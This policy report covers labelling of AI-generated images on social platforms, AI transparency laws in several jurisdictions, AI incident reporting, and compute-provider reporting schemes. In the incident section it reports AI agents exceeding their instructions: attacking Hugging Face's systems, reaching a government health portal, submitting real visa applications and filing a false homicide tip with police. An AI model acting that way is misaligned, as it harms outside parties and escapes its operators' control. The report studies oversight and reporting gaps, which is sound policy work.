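All these figures are for users who aren't trying to hide that their pictures are AI-made. Someone who wants people to believe the flood is real can post a screenshot of the picture instead, so platforms are least likely to label the pictures most likely to deceive.

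### What tests of real platforms found

The Washington Post made one video with Sora in October 2025, confirmed that it contained Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with their default settings. All eight removed the credentials, though several of them had helped to promote the technology. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was "Altered or synthetic content", and that notice was in a description that people had to click to see. One clip isn't enough to estimate how often platforms label AI-made content.

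Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a much larger test the same month. It published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Pinterest did best on images, labelling 55 per cent correctly. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said that labelling would improve.

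By March 2026, labelling of AI-made content had improved on every platform except Instagram. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, the tester made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or about 14 per cent. Given the sample size, its true rate could be roughly 9 to 22 per cent, still far below the rates for LinkedIn and Pinterest.

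IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) reported that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, so their missing labels were all on content from Google or Meta. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee but didn't seem to be attaching Content Credentials to content from its meta.ai site, which would leave platforms with no credentials to read. Other failures depended on the device used for the upload.

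These rates come from testers who posted openly and chose their own mix of tools, so they don't show what share of all AI-made posts gets a label. They also don't measure how often platforms label human work as AI-made, because Indicator posted only synthetic content.

Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A regulator that asked for a platform's internal counts might therefore learn about AI-made posts that carry no public label.

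### Who has to mark, declare and label

Article 50 of the EU AI Act places the main duties on the providers and deployers of AI generators. It applies from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Providers must mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. The omnibus law that postponed the high-risk rules gave generators already on the market a few extra months to comply. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of people, places or events. They must also label AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

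The Act doesn't treat a person using AI for private purposes as a deployer, so the policyholder who posted the flood picture doesn't have to label it. The insurer probably counts as a provider under this article because it offers the app under its own name, so it would have to make sure the app marks the pictures it generates.

Independent experts wrote the code of practice (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). It is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling AI-Generated*, 2026). Under an early draft from December 2025, providers were to combine several kinds of mark because no single kind was good enough.

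Article 50 doesn't require the social network to do anything with a mark. The network's duties come from the Digital Services Act, under which the largest platforms must assess the serious risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The possible steps listed in the Act include prominent labels on deepfakes and a way for users to flag such content. A platform can choose other measures, so removing metadata doesn't automatically break the law. The platform would still have to persuade the Commission that its measures were adequate, and the Commission can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

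California directly regulates how platforms handle marks. Its AI Transparency Act first applied to generators, in August 2026. SB 1000, which rewrote the Act, became law on 30 September and removed the threshold of a million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California. This makes it harder for a model host to argue that its own duty doesn't cover hobbyists' image models.

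Each generator must put a hidden disclosure in its images, video and audio where technically feasible. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026), the disclosure includes the provider, the system and its version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The provider must also offer a free tool for checking content. On 12 August 2026, ten days after the original version of this duty began, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of the detectors. The other seven companies may not have broken the law, which then covered only the larger generators.

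The platforms' turn comes on 1 January 2027. The duties cover social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than 2 million monthly users. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces a law that revised these duties before they began. A platform must:

- look for provenance data in the content it distributes
- show whether the data identifies the content as AI-made or as recorded by a camera, and name the system or device
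- let users inspect the data
- avoid knowingly removing it, where technically feasible, including from copies that users download.

If a platform offers the data as a separate download, it must use a format that is hard to attach to unrelated content. Otherwise a forger could attach a real photograph's record to a fake one. The platform may ignore marks that don't follow a widely adopted standard, including a generator's private watermark.

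Platforms face the same $5,000 penalty as model hosts, and the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) counts each day as a separate violation. If a court found one violation a day, a platform that ignored the duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million. That is a small sum for a company with billions in advertising revenue, though a court might find several violations on the same day.

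China places duties on everyone in the chain. Under its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, generators must add visible labels and metadata containing the service's name or code and a reference number for the content. Users must declare AI-made content when they post it. The platform then checks each upload and grades it by the evidence:

- If the metadata shows that AI made the content, the platform labels it as AI-generated.
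- If there is no such metadata but the user declares it, the platform says that it may be AI-generated.
- If neither exists but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

The platform also adds its name and reference number to the metadata, so an investigator who finds a copy elsewhere may be able to trace where it appeared. App stores have to ask developers whether an app offers AI generation and, if so, check its labelling materials before listing it. This is more like a customer check than a report, because it happens before the app reaches the public and gives the store a reason to reject it.

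India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026, effective 20 February. Services that generate realistic synthetic images, audio or video must label them and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata. Social networks with more than 5 million registered users in India must ask users to declare synthetic content when they post, check the declarations with technical measures, and label any synthetic content. A platform that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic content through can lose its legal protection against liability for users' posts.

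| Regime | Generator | User | Platform | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Adds marks that software can detect | Organisations label deepfakes and some text | The largest reduce risks, with labels as one option | 2 August 2026 for Article 50 |
| California | Adds a hidden disclosure and offers a checking tool | No duty for ordinary users | Finds, shows and keeps standard marks | 2 August 2026; platforms 1 January 2027 |
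| China | Adds visible labels and metadata | Declares AI-made posts | Checks, grades and labels; app stores check apps | 1 September 2025 |
| India | Adds labels and, where feasible, metadata | Declares synthetic posts on large platforms | Checks declarations and labels | 20 February 2026 |

When the metadata is gone, platforms can still ask users to declare AI-made content, but this depends on users being honest. India requires platforms to check these declarations or risk losing their protection from liability for what users post. This could lead platforms to label too much, just as banks can over-report suspicious transactions, because a missed label may hurt the platform while a wrong one mainly harms the person who made the content.

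### Human work with an AI label, and AI work without one

In 2024 Meta began labeling images on Facebook and Instagram as made with AI. Photographers complained that the label appeared on photographs they had only edited in Photoshop, which automatically adds Content Credentials, The Verge reported. In such cases the metadata could correctly record the use of an editing tool, even though the label wrongly described the whole picture as AI-made. Meta changed the label to "AI Info", which is less likely to be wrong, but viewers may see it both on a photograph with a speck of dust removed and on a fabricated image of a flooded street.

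California's requirement to record whether AI created or altered content would let platforms distinguish AI-generated content from AI-edited content. Both California and the EU exempt some minor edits from marking. From 2028, new recording devices sold in California must by default embed the maker's name, the device model and the time of recording in what they capture, and platforms will have to show this information too. A photographer accused of posting a fake could then point to the camera's record. Many genuine pictures will still lack one, because people will keep using older cameras and sharing screenshots.

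Platforms make more mistakes when they guess from the picture itself. The Post described commercial tools that look for traces of AI as unreliable, and said platforms had not widely adopted them. As with tests for training runs, a small error rate matters when most of the material is innocent. If one uploaded picture in 20 is AI-made, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest, about 30 per cent of its labels would be on human work. China's "suspected" grade at least lets viewers know that the evidence is weaker, but a photographer would still need a way to contest the label.

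A platform may still have only a guess to go on. The start-up in the invented example could have deleted the marking software from the open-weight model it downloaded. Every picture from the insurer's app would then arrive with no mark, and a platform that fully followed California's rules would have nothing to show next to it. Some commercial services have also left marks out. The Post found that a version of Sora for software developers added neither the visible logo nor Content Credentials.

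Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage found that labels informed people that content was fake, according to the Post. But viewers who grow used to seeing labels on AI-made pictures may take an unlabelled one to be real. Chatbots are a poor substitute for labels. In one test reported by The Decoder, ChatGPT failed to identify 92 per cent of the fake Sora videos.

### What a platform's figures can establish

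A platform can count the posts it has labelled, how many people saw them and which accounts posted them. Neither the developer nor the model host can supply these figures. They are good evidence of how labelled content spreads but weaker evidence of how much AI-made content exists. TikTok says it has labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-generated, according to *Content Credentials (C2PA)*, a guide by the marketing company Makeinfluence. That number includes videos that users labelled themselves but not AI-made videos that TikTok missed.

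A rising count of labels is also ambiguous. If a platform labels 22 million posts in January and 44 million in June, people may be posting twice as much AI-made content, or the platform may have stopped deleting metadata. A regulator could find out which by posting its own test pictures, as Indicator did. If the platform labelled 22 per cent of them in January and 44 per cent in June, the estimated number of AI-made posts would be about 100 million in both months. This assumes that ordinary users post the same mix of content as the testers, which is unlikely to be exactly true, but regular tests with the same mix would still show whether the platform's detection had changed.

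Independent tests matter most for companies that run both a generator and a platform, such as Google, which owns YouTube, and Meta, which owns Instagram. A low count of AI-made posts on Instagram might mean that few people post them, that Meta's generator doesn't mark them properly, or that Instagram doesn't show the marks. Meta would be reporting on its own performance in the last two cases.

The account name identifies who posted the picture, which may not be who made it. Someone might have copied the flood picture from a private chat, or a news site might have posted it to expose it as a fake. The earliest post on one platform may also be a copy from another.

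A mark can identify the service that made the content, but often a different company trained the model. The Content Credentials on the Post's test video mentioned Sora and listed OpenAI as the issuer, and OpenAI both ran the service and trained the model. The flood picture's mark would probably name the insurer's app. California's list of required contents does not include the start-up that adapted the model or the developer that first trained it, so a regulator would have to ask the insurer which model the app used.

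The mark's unique identifier could help find the person who made the picture. The social network can read the identifier, but California's rules don't require the network to keep or show personal information, and the law separates data that could identify a user from data about the system. Only the insurer could match the identifier to a particular customer's request, and only if it had kept its logs.

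## Incident reports and who notices first

An AI system that enters someone else's computer or files a false document usually leaves nothing to identify it, unlike a generated picture, which may carry a mark that leads an investigator back to the app that made it. In 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software and websites themselves, did both. In the best-known case, the victim noticed within days but didn't know whose agents were responsible. In several others, the developer could have recognised its own model but took weeks or months to look.

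### Who has to report, and how quickly

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report "serious incidents" to the national supervisor. These are events involving an AI system that lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, this duty will have little effect before December 2027.

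Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have a similar duty under Article 55, but the Act sets no deadline in days for them. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models allows two days to report serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

California's SB 53 has a much narrower definition. A "critical safety incident" is one of the following:

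- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, in the law's sense of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage, comes about
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

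New York's RAISE Act uses much the same wording but gives developers less time.

| Law | Who reports | Who receives it | Time allowed once the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider; a deployer must tell the provider and the supervisor | National supervisor | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Provider | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
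| California SB 53 | Developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The FRONTIER Act, which would send incident reports to the Commerce Department, has competitors. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) described a bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran that would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity. The Commerce Department would then have 48 hours to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders. According to Legal 500's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026), House Democratic committee leaders didn't wait for a statute and asked five AI companies to voluntarily tell Congress about incidents within 48 hours of detecting them.

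None of the laws in the table requires a compute provider, a model host or the victim of another company's agent to report anything. The EU comes closest with its duty on deployers, but a company attacked by someone else's agent isn't deploying that agent. California lets any member of the public, including a victim, report a critical safety incident. The victim may also have reporting duties under other laws. Under EU data protection law, for instance, an organisation generally has 72 hours to tell its regulator about a breach of personal data. That notice covers what happened to the data, and the organisation may not know that an AI agent was involved.

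### What happened in 2026

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | Who identified the developer | Who heard, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI, 20 July | The public, from Hugging Face, 16 July |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | June | OpenAI, August | OpenAI | Australian government, 10 September |
| Attack during a test of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic | Anthropic | The public, 9 September; Anthropic also told the victim |
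| False homicide tip in Philadelphia | 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September | Anthropic | Police, 7 October |
| Visa applications on a State Department site | One in May, 19 in August | Anthropic, late September | Anthropic | White House task force, 9 October |

Hugging Face, the model repository, disclosed the attack three days after it ended. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days after that. Each company knew things the other could not. Hugging Face could check that its published software was clean, while OpenAI knew it had switched off the safety filters that normally restrict hacking to test the agents' cyber skills. Virtualization Review (2026) reported both facts, and that OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and the research groups METR and Redwood Research to review the incident.

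The other cases moved much more slowly. OpenAI's agent reached the Medicare portal in June, so at least ten weeks passed before the Australian government heard about it. By then OpenAI had known for 10 to 40 days, depending on when in August it found out. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) called the incident the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website.

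The dates are most complete for Philadelphia. Anthropic had told its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to make up and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and the model filled in a police form about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic found the tip after 72 days and gave notice nine days later, 81 days after the tip was submitted. The police called the delay "unacceptable". A deadline that starts at discovery would have applied to only the last nine days.

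The police could not have named the developer on their own. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the model left the fields for a name and contact details blank. Anderson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police found the tip in the website's records after Anthropic got in touch.

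Developers often looked for incidents only after another company had disclosed one. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search more than 141,000 test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet when it shouldn't have. PBS reported that the search found three attacks on outside organisations. That is about one run in 47,000, so a random check of 1,000 runs would have had roughly a 2 per cent chance of finding any of them. Anthropic later found a fourth, the January attack. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reported that the same outside company, Irregular, had built the tests in all four cases.

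Outside researchers sometimes notice an incident before the developer or the victim does. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reported that the research lab Transluce had recorded a failed attack by agents on a US Education Department website. Transluce could only presume that the agents were linked to OpenAI. By November, AI companies had disclosed several incidents only after independent researchers discovered them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

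These cases can't show how often victims notice before developers do, because incidents that nobody noticed are missing from the record. Victims are probably more likely to notice larger attacks. A large attack on a technology company with its own security staff stands out, but one odd form submission on a public website looks like the junk such sites receive every day.

### Would the laws have covered these cases?

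The cases in the table probably did not have to be reported in California or New York. Nobody died or was injured in them, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) noted that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories had caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. The clause on deceptive models might fit the Hugging Face attack, but only if the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Haiku 4.5, which contacted the police, is one of Anthropic's smaller models and may fall below the states' threshold of 10^26 operations.

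If the laws had applied, giving notice nine days after discovery would have met California's deadline but missed New York's.

European law covers more kinds of harm. An intrusion that exposed health records could count as a breach of rights that EU law protects, and a serious intrusion into another company's systems could fall under the code's five-day limit. It is less clear whether the law covers models still in testing, because the duties for general-purpose models apply to models on the EU market. OpenAI described the Hugging Face agents as running on an internal research prototype.

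On 16 October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, with a definition that fits the 2026 cases much better. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent compromises the limits its operator set by taking significant actions nobody instructed it to take, even if no outsider is affected. The definition excludes events in which an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. The practices also cover near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one. Hoefer points out that the visa applications look like a control incident, since the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but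 submitted the real one.

### The White House says notification is mandatory

On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its account of the false filings, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force President Trump had announced five days earlier, issued a statement about them. The statement required AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. A spokesman for the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency whose chairman helps lead the force, said on X that the process was "not optional". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quoted a warning that failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated".

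The statement doesn't appear to have any legal basis of its own. It called notification a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* noted that the report of the requirement named no way of checking compliance and no penalty. A federal agency normally creates a binding duty by issuing a rule under authority from Congress. The force is a coordinating group that the president announced in a social media post, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reported that the force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary, so it doesn't create a binding duty either.

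Regulators could still use existing powers to penalize companies that hide incidents. Jay Clayton, who leads the force, said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with AI wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company that publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one might face a case for deception. It can also demand documents. UA.News' *FTC США вимагає свідчень від керівників Anthropic*, a Ukrainian article citing The Hill, reported that the commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic and was seeking testimony from Anthropic's executives. But the FTC has to suspect a company before it can subpoena it, so subpoenas don't make companies unknown to the commission come forward.

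Criminal law fits poorly because most offences require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. Pennsylvania's ban on false reports to the police, for example, covers "a person" who knows the report is false. The Defense Production Act may be the closest existing basis for a real reporting duty. President Biden used it in 2023 to order developers to report. To use it again, a president would need to issue an order and have the Commerce Department collect the information.

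Officials were still working out the details in November. The force had put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, in charge of designing the reporting process, and at a meeting on 12 November he described progress on national standards for it. The force also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report AI-powered attacks. The administration therefore describes reporting as a duty for developers but as voluntary for victims.

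### Telling each other

A report to a government doesn't help a victim who never hears of it. In its statement, the task force told developers to notify the affected parties, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) states that the company had notified each government agency involved. The company withheld the agencies' names from the public, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That seems reasonable for a public report, but the regulator should receive the names so that it can check with the victims that the developer's account is complete.

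The law gives less support to messages in the other direction, to providers. In the EU, a deployer that identifies a serious incident involving a high-risk system must tell the provider immediately, and the code of practice asks model providers to give users and other outsiders a way to report incidents to them. Both depend on the person reporting the incident knowing which company to contact. Neither Hugging Face, on 16 July, nor the police in Philadelphia knew this.

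Compute providers could forward complaints from people who don't know whom to contact. Suppose a public library finds 400 strange submissions on its website, all from a cloud company's machines. The library can't learn who rented the machines, but the cloud company could forward the complaint to its customer without identifying the customer to the library. If the customer is a reseller, it would pass the complaint on. A duty to forward complaints would not require judging whether a model had misbehaved, so it would be less likely to produce defensive reporting than a duty to spot dangerous AI. It would fail if a reseller ignored the complaint, and if the developer ran the agents on its own machines, the complaint would reach nobody outside the developer.

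Outside evaluators could also report incidents. Baker Botts reported that Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill that would give registered evaluators 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about certain imminent risks. Evaluators can recognise the model because they know whose model they are testing, but they may not be the first to notice an incident. Irregular built the tests in the four Anthropic cases, and its customer found the attacks months later.

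Both developers and victims have reasons to keep quiet. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed and when engineers knew could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps people trying to prevent the next incident. A 2015 US law gives victims some legal protection when they share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire in December 2026.

### Keeping the logs

Developers found most of the 2026 incidents by reading records of what their models had done weeks or months before. Anthropic could investigate the January attack only because it still had the transcripts. It also gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, under an agreement that Anthropic said would initially run for eight weeks. This lets METR check whether the same behaviour occurred on ordinary days, which the developer might not think to do.

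EU deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep logs for six months. At least 221 days passed between the January attack and its disclosure on 9 September, so a company following a six-month rule could have lawfully deleted the evidence before anyone knew it mattered. A victim's records may disappear sooner. If the Philadelphia website had deleted spam after 60 days, the police would have had only Anthropic's account of what the model wrote.

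A duty to preserve logs should therefore start when the model acts, because the logs may already be gone by the time someone discovers an incident. Keeping logs for a year would have covered every case in the table. The usual objection is privacy, since transcripts can contain whatever users type. Privacy matters a great deal for a public chatbot, but the Anthropic cases in the table and the Hugging Face attack came from tests or internal use, where most of the text belongs to the developer and long storage intrudes on few people.

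The developer must also be unable to edit the logs without leaving a trace. The voluntary federal practices recommend that companies keep tamper-resistant logs, and that they reconstruct what an agent did, find the cause and strengthen controls before restarting the system. The EU's Article 73 addresses the same risk by requiring a provider to inform the authorities before it alters a high-risk system during its investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

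## Combining reports from both sides

A developer decides what goes into its logs, even if they are tamper-resistant. A separate record held by another company can reveal omissions, as employers' wage reports do for the tax office. An AI regulator could compare the developer's and the compute provider's reports of the same training run, require the provider to report only when the developer has not, require resellers to pass on their customers' names, or consult the provider's records only when an investigation needs them.

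### A know-your-customer scheme for compute

In 2023 Egan and Heim proposed adapting banks' customer checks to cloud computing. The checks would apply to customers that used about as much compute as the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

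With a threshold of 10^26 operations, a customer running 20,000 chips like the H100 at 40 per cent utilisation would trigger the first warning after about 73 days and the second after 117. The provider would then have 29 days to finish. It would usually know about the customer's plans much earlier, because customers have to negotiate orders of this size with its sales staff.

The provider would collect proof of incorporation, a tax number or equivalent, the names of directors, and the nationality and home address of every beneficial owner. It would ask what the chips were for and, where relevant, who was subletting them. It would keep records of refusals as well as sales, and report only customers that matched a government list of "high-risk" features, which might include a place on a sanctions list, unclear funding, or a request for far more compute than current leading models need. Checking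 a sanctions list is easy, but deciding whether a customer has "strong links to a country of concern" requires judgement, so providers could file defensive reports under that part of the scheme, as banks do.

In 2022, American financial firms spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime. Egan and Heim expect a much smaller burden on compute providers because few customers would qualify. They also warn against weak enforcement. American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

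The US government's 2023 order on AI applied customer checks only to foreigners, while American developers were to report on themselves. Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that providers should also identify domestic customers above the threshold and keep records of their use, which the government could compare with the developers' own reports. This would probably need a new law, because the legal authority for checking foreign customers covers transactions with foreigners, and Heim and colleagues doubt that the Defense Production Act allows the government to permanently collect information about Americans from providers.

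### Matching two reports of the same run

So that the two reports can be matched, the developer would report a run's size, dates and location, and the legal name of the company responsible. The provider would report its customer's legal name, the number and type of chips, and the dates. The provider should file before it sees the developer's figures, because copied figures would not confirm the developer's report.

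The nearest official precedent is a US proposal of September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), which would have required quarterly reports from AI developers and from owners of large computing clusters. Owners would have had to report only a cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Officials could have checked whether a reported run was possible on those machines, but not whether a customer had carried out another run in secret. The proposal never took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security had already sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing models the proposal covered, but such a survey can't reach companies the bureau doesn't know about.

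In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose a fuller report from the provider. Twice a year, cloud companies would tell the bureau or an accredited auditor how many operations each large customer had used, and support the figure with billing records. They designed the report to enforce possible limits on sales of compute to foreign customers, but it could also be used to check a developer's filing. They rate its effectiveness as medium, because a sophisticated customer could still evade it.

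The regulator would need to allow for honest differences between the two reports. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example could perform at most about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the developer reports a run of 6 × 10^25, it is claiming to have used 39 per cent of that capacity, which is plausible. If it reports 5 × 10^24, it is claiming about 3 per cent, and the regulator should ask what the chips were used for the rest of the time. There may be an innocent explanation, since Egan and Heim note that a whole project can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run. The developer should therefore account for all its chip-hours, including failed runs and experiments.

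*The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) describes a commercial version of matching for companies that buy AI services from several suppliers. The buyer records each use as it happens and compares its records with the suppliers' final bills. Charges without a matching record can reveal use that nobody approved, and records without a matching charge can reveal billing errors. A regulator could also check each party's reports for entries missing from the other's, once both reporting periods had closed.

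| What the regulator finds | Possible explanations | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Only the provider reported | The developer didn't file, or the work wasn't reportable | What did the customer use the chips for? |
| Only the developer reported | It used its own chips, or a provider that didn't file | Where did the run take place? |
| Far more chip-hours than the run needed | Experiments, idle chips or an undeclared model | What accounts for the remaining hours? |
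| A run too large for the reported chips | A second provider or a counting error | Who else supplied chips? |

Software could do the first comparison, which matters because the bureau has a relatively small budget and outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would fully make up the shortfall.

A customer could also stay below the threshold by splitting its work among several providers. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch this. American competition law may restrict such sharing, but private set intersection would let two providers learn which customers they have in common without revealing the others. Heim and colleagues add that each provider should record how fast a customer's rented chips could compute together, as well as the total computation used, since a customer might rent enough chips for a reportable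 run and move to another provider halfway through.

### Checking an agreement between countries

Compute records could also help governments check whether other countries are keeping an agreement on AI. Under the scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, companies that own or use thousands of AI chips would declare their chips and what they do with them, using technology that keeps their models and data secret. Inspectors would then look for false declarations, truthful declarations of forbidden work, undeclared work on known chips, and undeclared chips. Anyone cheating would choose the violation that was hardest to detect, so the scheme would be about as reliable as its weakest check.

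A company could also exceed the limit by splitting its hidden computation between two methods, keeping each part under the limit. If the limit were 10^26 operations, it could hide 6 × 10^25 behind a false declaration and carry out another 6 × 10^25 on secret chips, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. The scheme therefore allows for a lower limit on each check, such as half the overall one.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven included a registry of where chips are, five included reports on how much compute companies use, and two included customer checks by compute providers. Only one included both usage reports and customer checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is sceptical that customer checks would work between countries. A likely reason is that a government planning to cheat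 could tell its own cloud companies what to report.

Both sides' records also miss undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips could be traced to the company that owned them. Of the rest, 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If better methods let developers train dangerous models on fewer chips, searching for hidden sites would stop working before monitoring known ones did.

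### When the developer has not reported

Matching gives the regulator a report on every large customer, including those that have filed honestly. A fallback duty would produce far fewer reports. The developer would notify the regulator, receive a numbered receipt and show it to the provider. If a customer passed a set number of chip-hours without a valid receipt, the provider would report the customer's name, chips and dates.

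This would extend the proof of notification that Heim and colleagues suggest for very large orders. They also suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. A missing receipt is easier to recognise than a suspicious pattern of use, so providers would have less reason to report defensively. The regulator would write to the customer first, since the customer might have nothing to report if, for example, it is running a weather forecast.

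A developer could get around this by declaring a small training run, collecting a receipt and then training a larger model. To prevent that, the receipt could state how many chip-hours it covers, and the provider would report any customer that used more. The receipt would still not show whether the developer's safety results were true.

A fallback system also needs to distinguish companies that have stopped training from companies that have stopped reporting. Under the 2024 US proposal, a company that no longer met the criteria for reporting would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed.

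China's labelling rules include a fallback, under which the platform relies on its own evidence only when neither the metadata nor the user has declared a picture AI-made. For training runs, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that reporting duties could also help show who broke the rules. A provider's report would cast suspicion on the customer, while failure to report something the provider should have noticed would cast suspicion on the provider. A missing receipt would make that failure easier to prove.

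### Passing names up the chain

A pass-through duty requires each reseller to identify its customer and pass the name on. The 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers included this duty, and the American rule of November 2026 has a similar effect. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate anyone subletting from a large customer.

The Two-Ledger Model includes a technique that could make the chain easier to check. When one party delegates work to another, it signs a record containing a hash of the previous record, and these links can extend across several companies. A compute provider could sign a record showing that it rented 2,000 chips to a reseller, and the reseller could sign linked records for its own customers. If those customers' records covered only 1,700 chips, the regulator would ask who had used the other 300, and a reseller that couldn't answer could lose its supply.

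Resellers would be reluctant to show their customer lists to a provider that might approach those customers directly. They could encrypt the names so that only the regulator could read them. The provider would then know that the reseller had supplied a name for every chip, but not what the names were.

The paperwork would fall mostly on small firms. Avellar and Grunewald describe the same problem in chip sales, where a few large distributors supply many scattered small resellers. They consider it impractical to follow every chip through that network. Rentals are easier to follow because the provider still controls the machines and can make the paperwork a condition of access. But the signatures show only which company dealt with which. If the last customer is a shell company, the signatures will identify only the shell, and someone will still have to look for its owner.

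### Records that open on request

Under the least intrusive design, the provider keeps its records and gives them to the regulator only when asked about a particular customer. Heim and colleagues note that some governments already require telecoms companies to keep customer data for a set time. The 2024 US proposal combined such requests with quarterly reports, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

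A data-centre operator could keep a simple register of each job, with its size, purpose and model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that such a register could probably be falsified, for example by listing one large job as several small ones. Detailed records would be harder to fake but would contain more of the customer's secrets.

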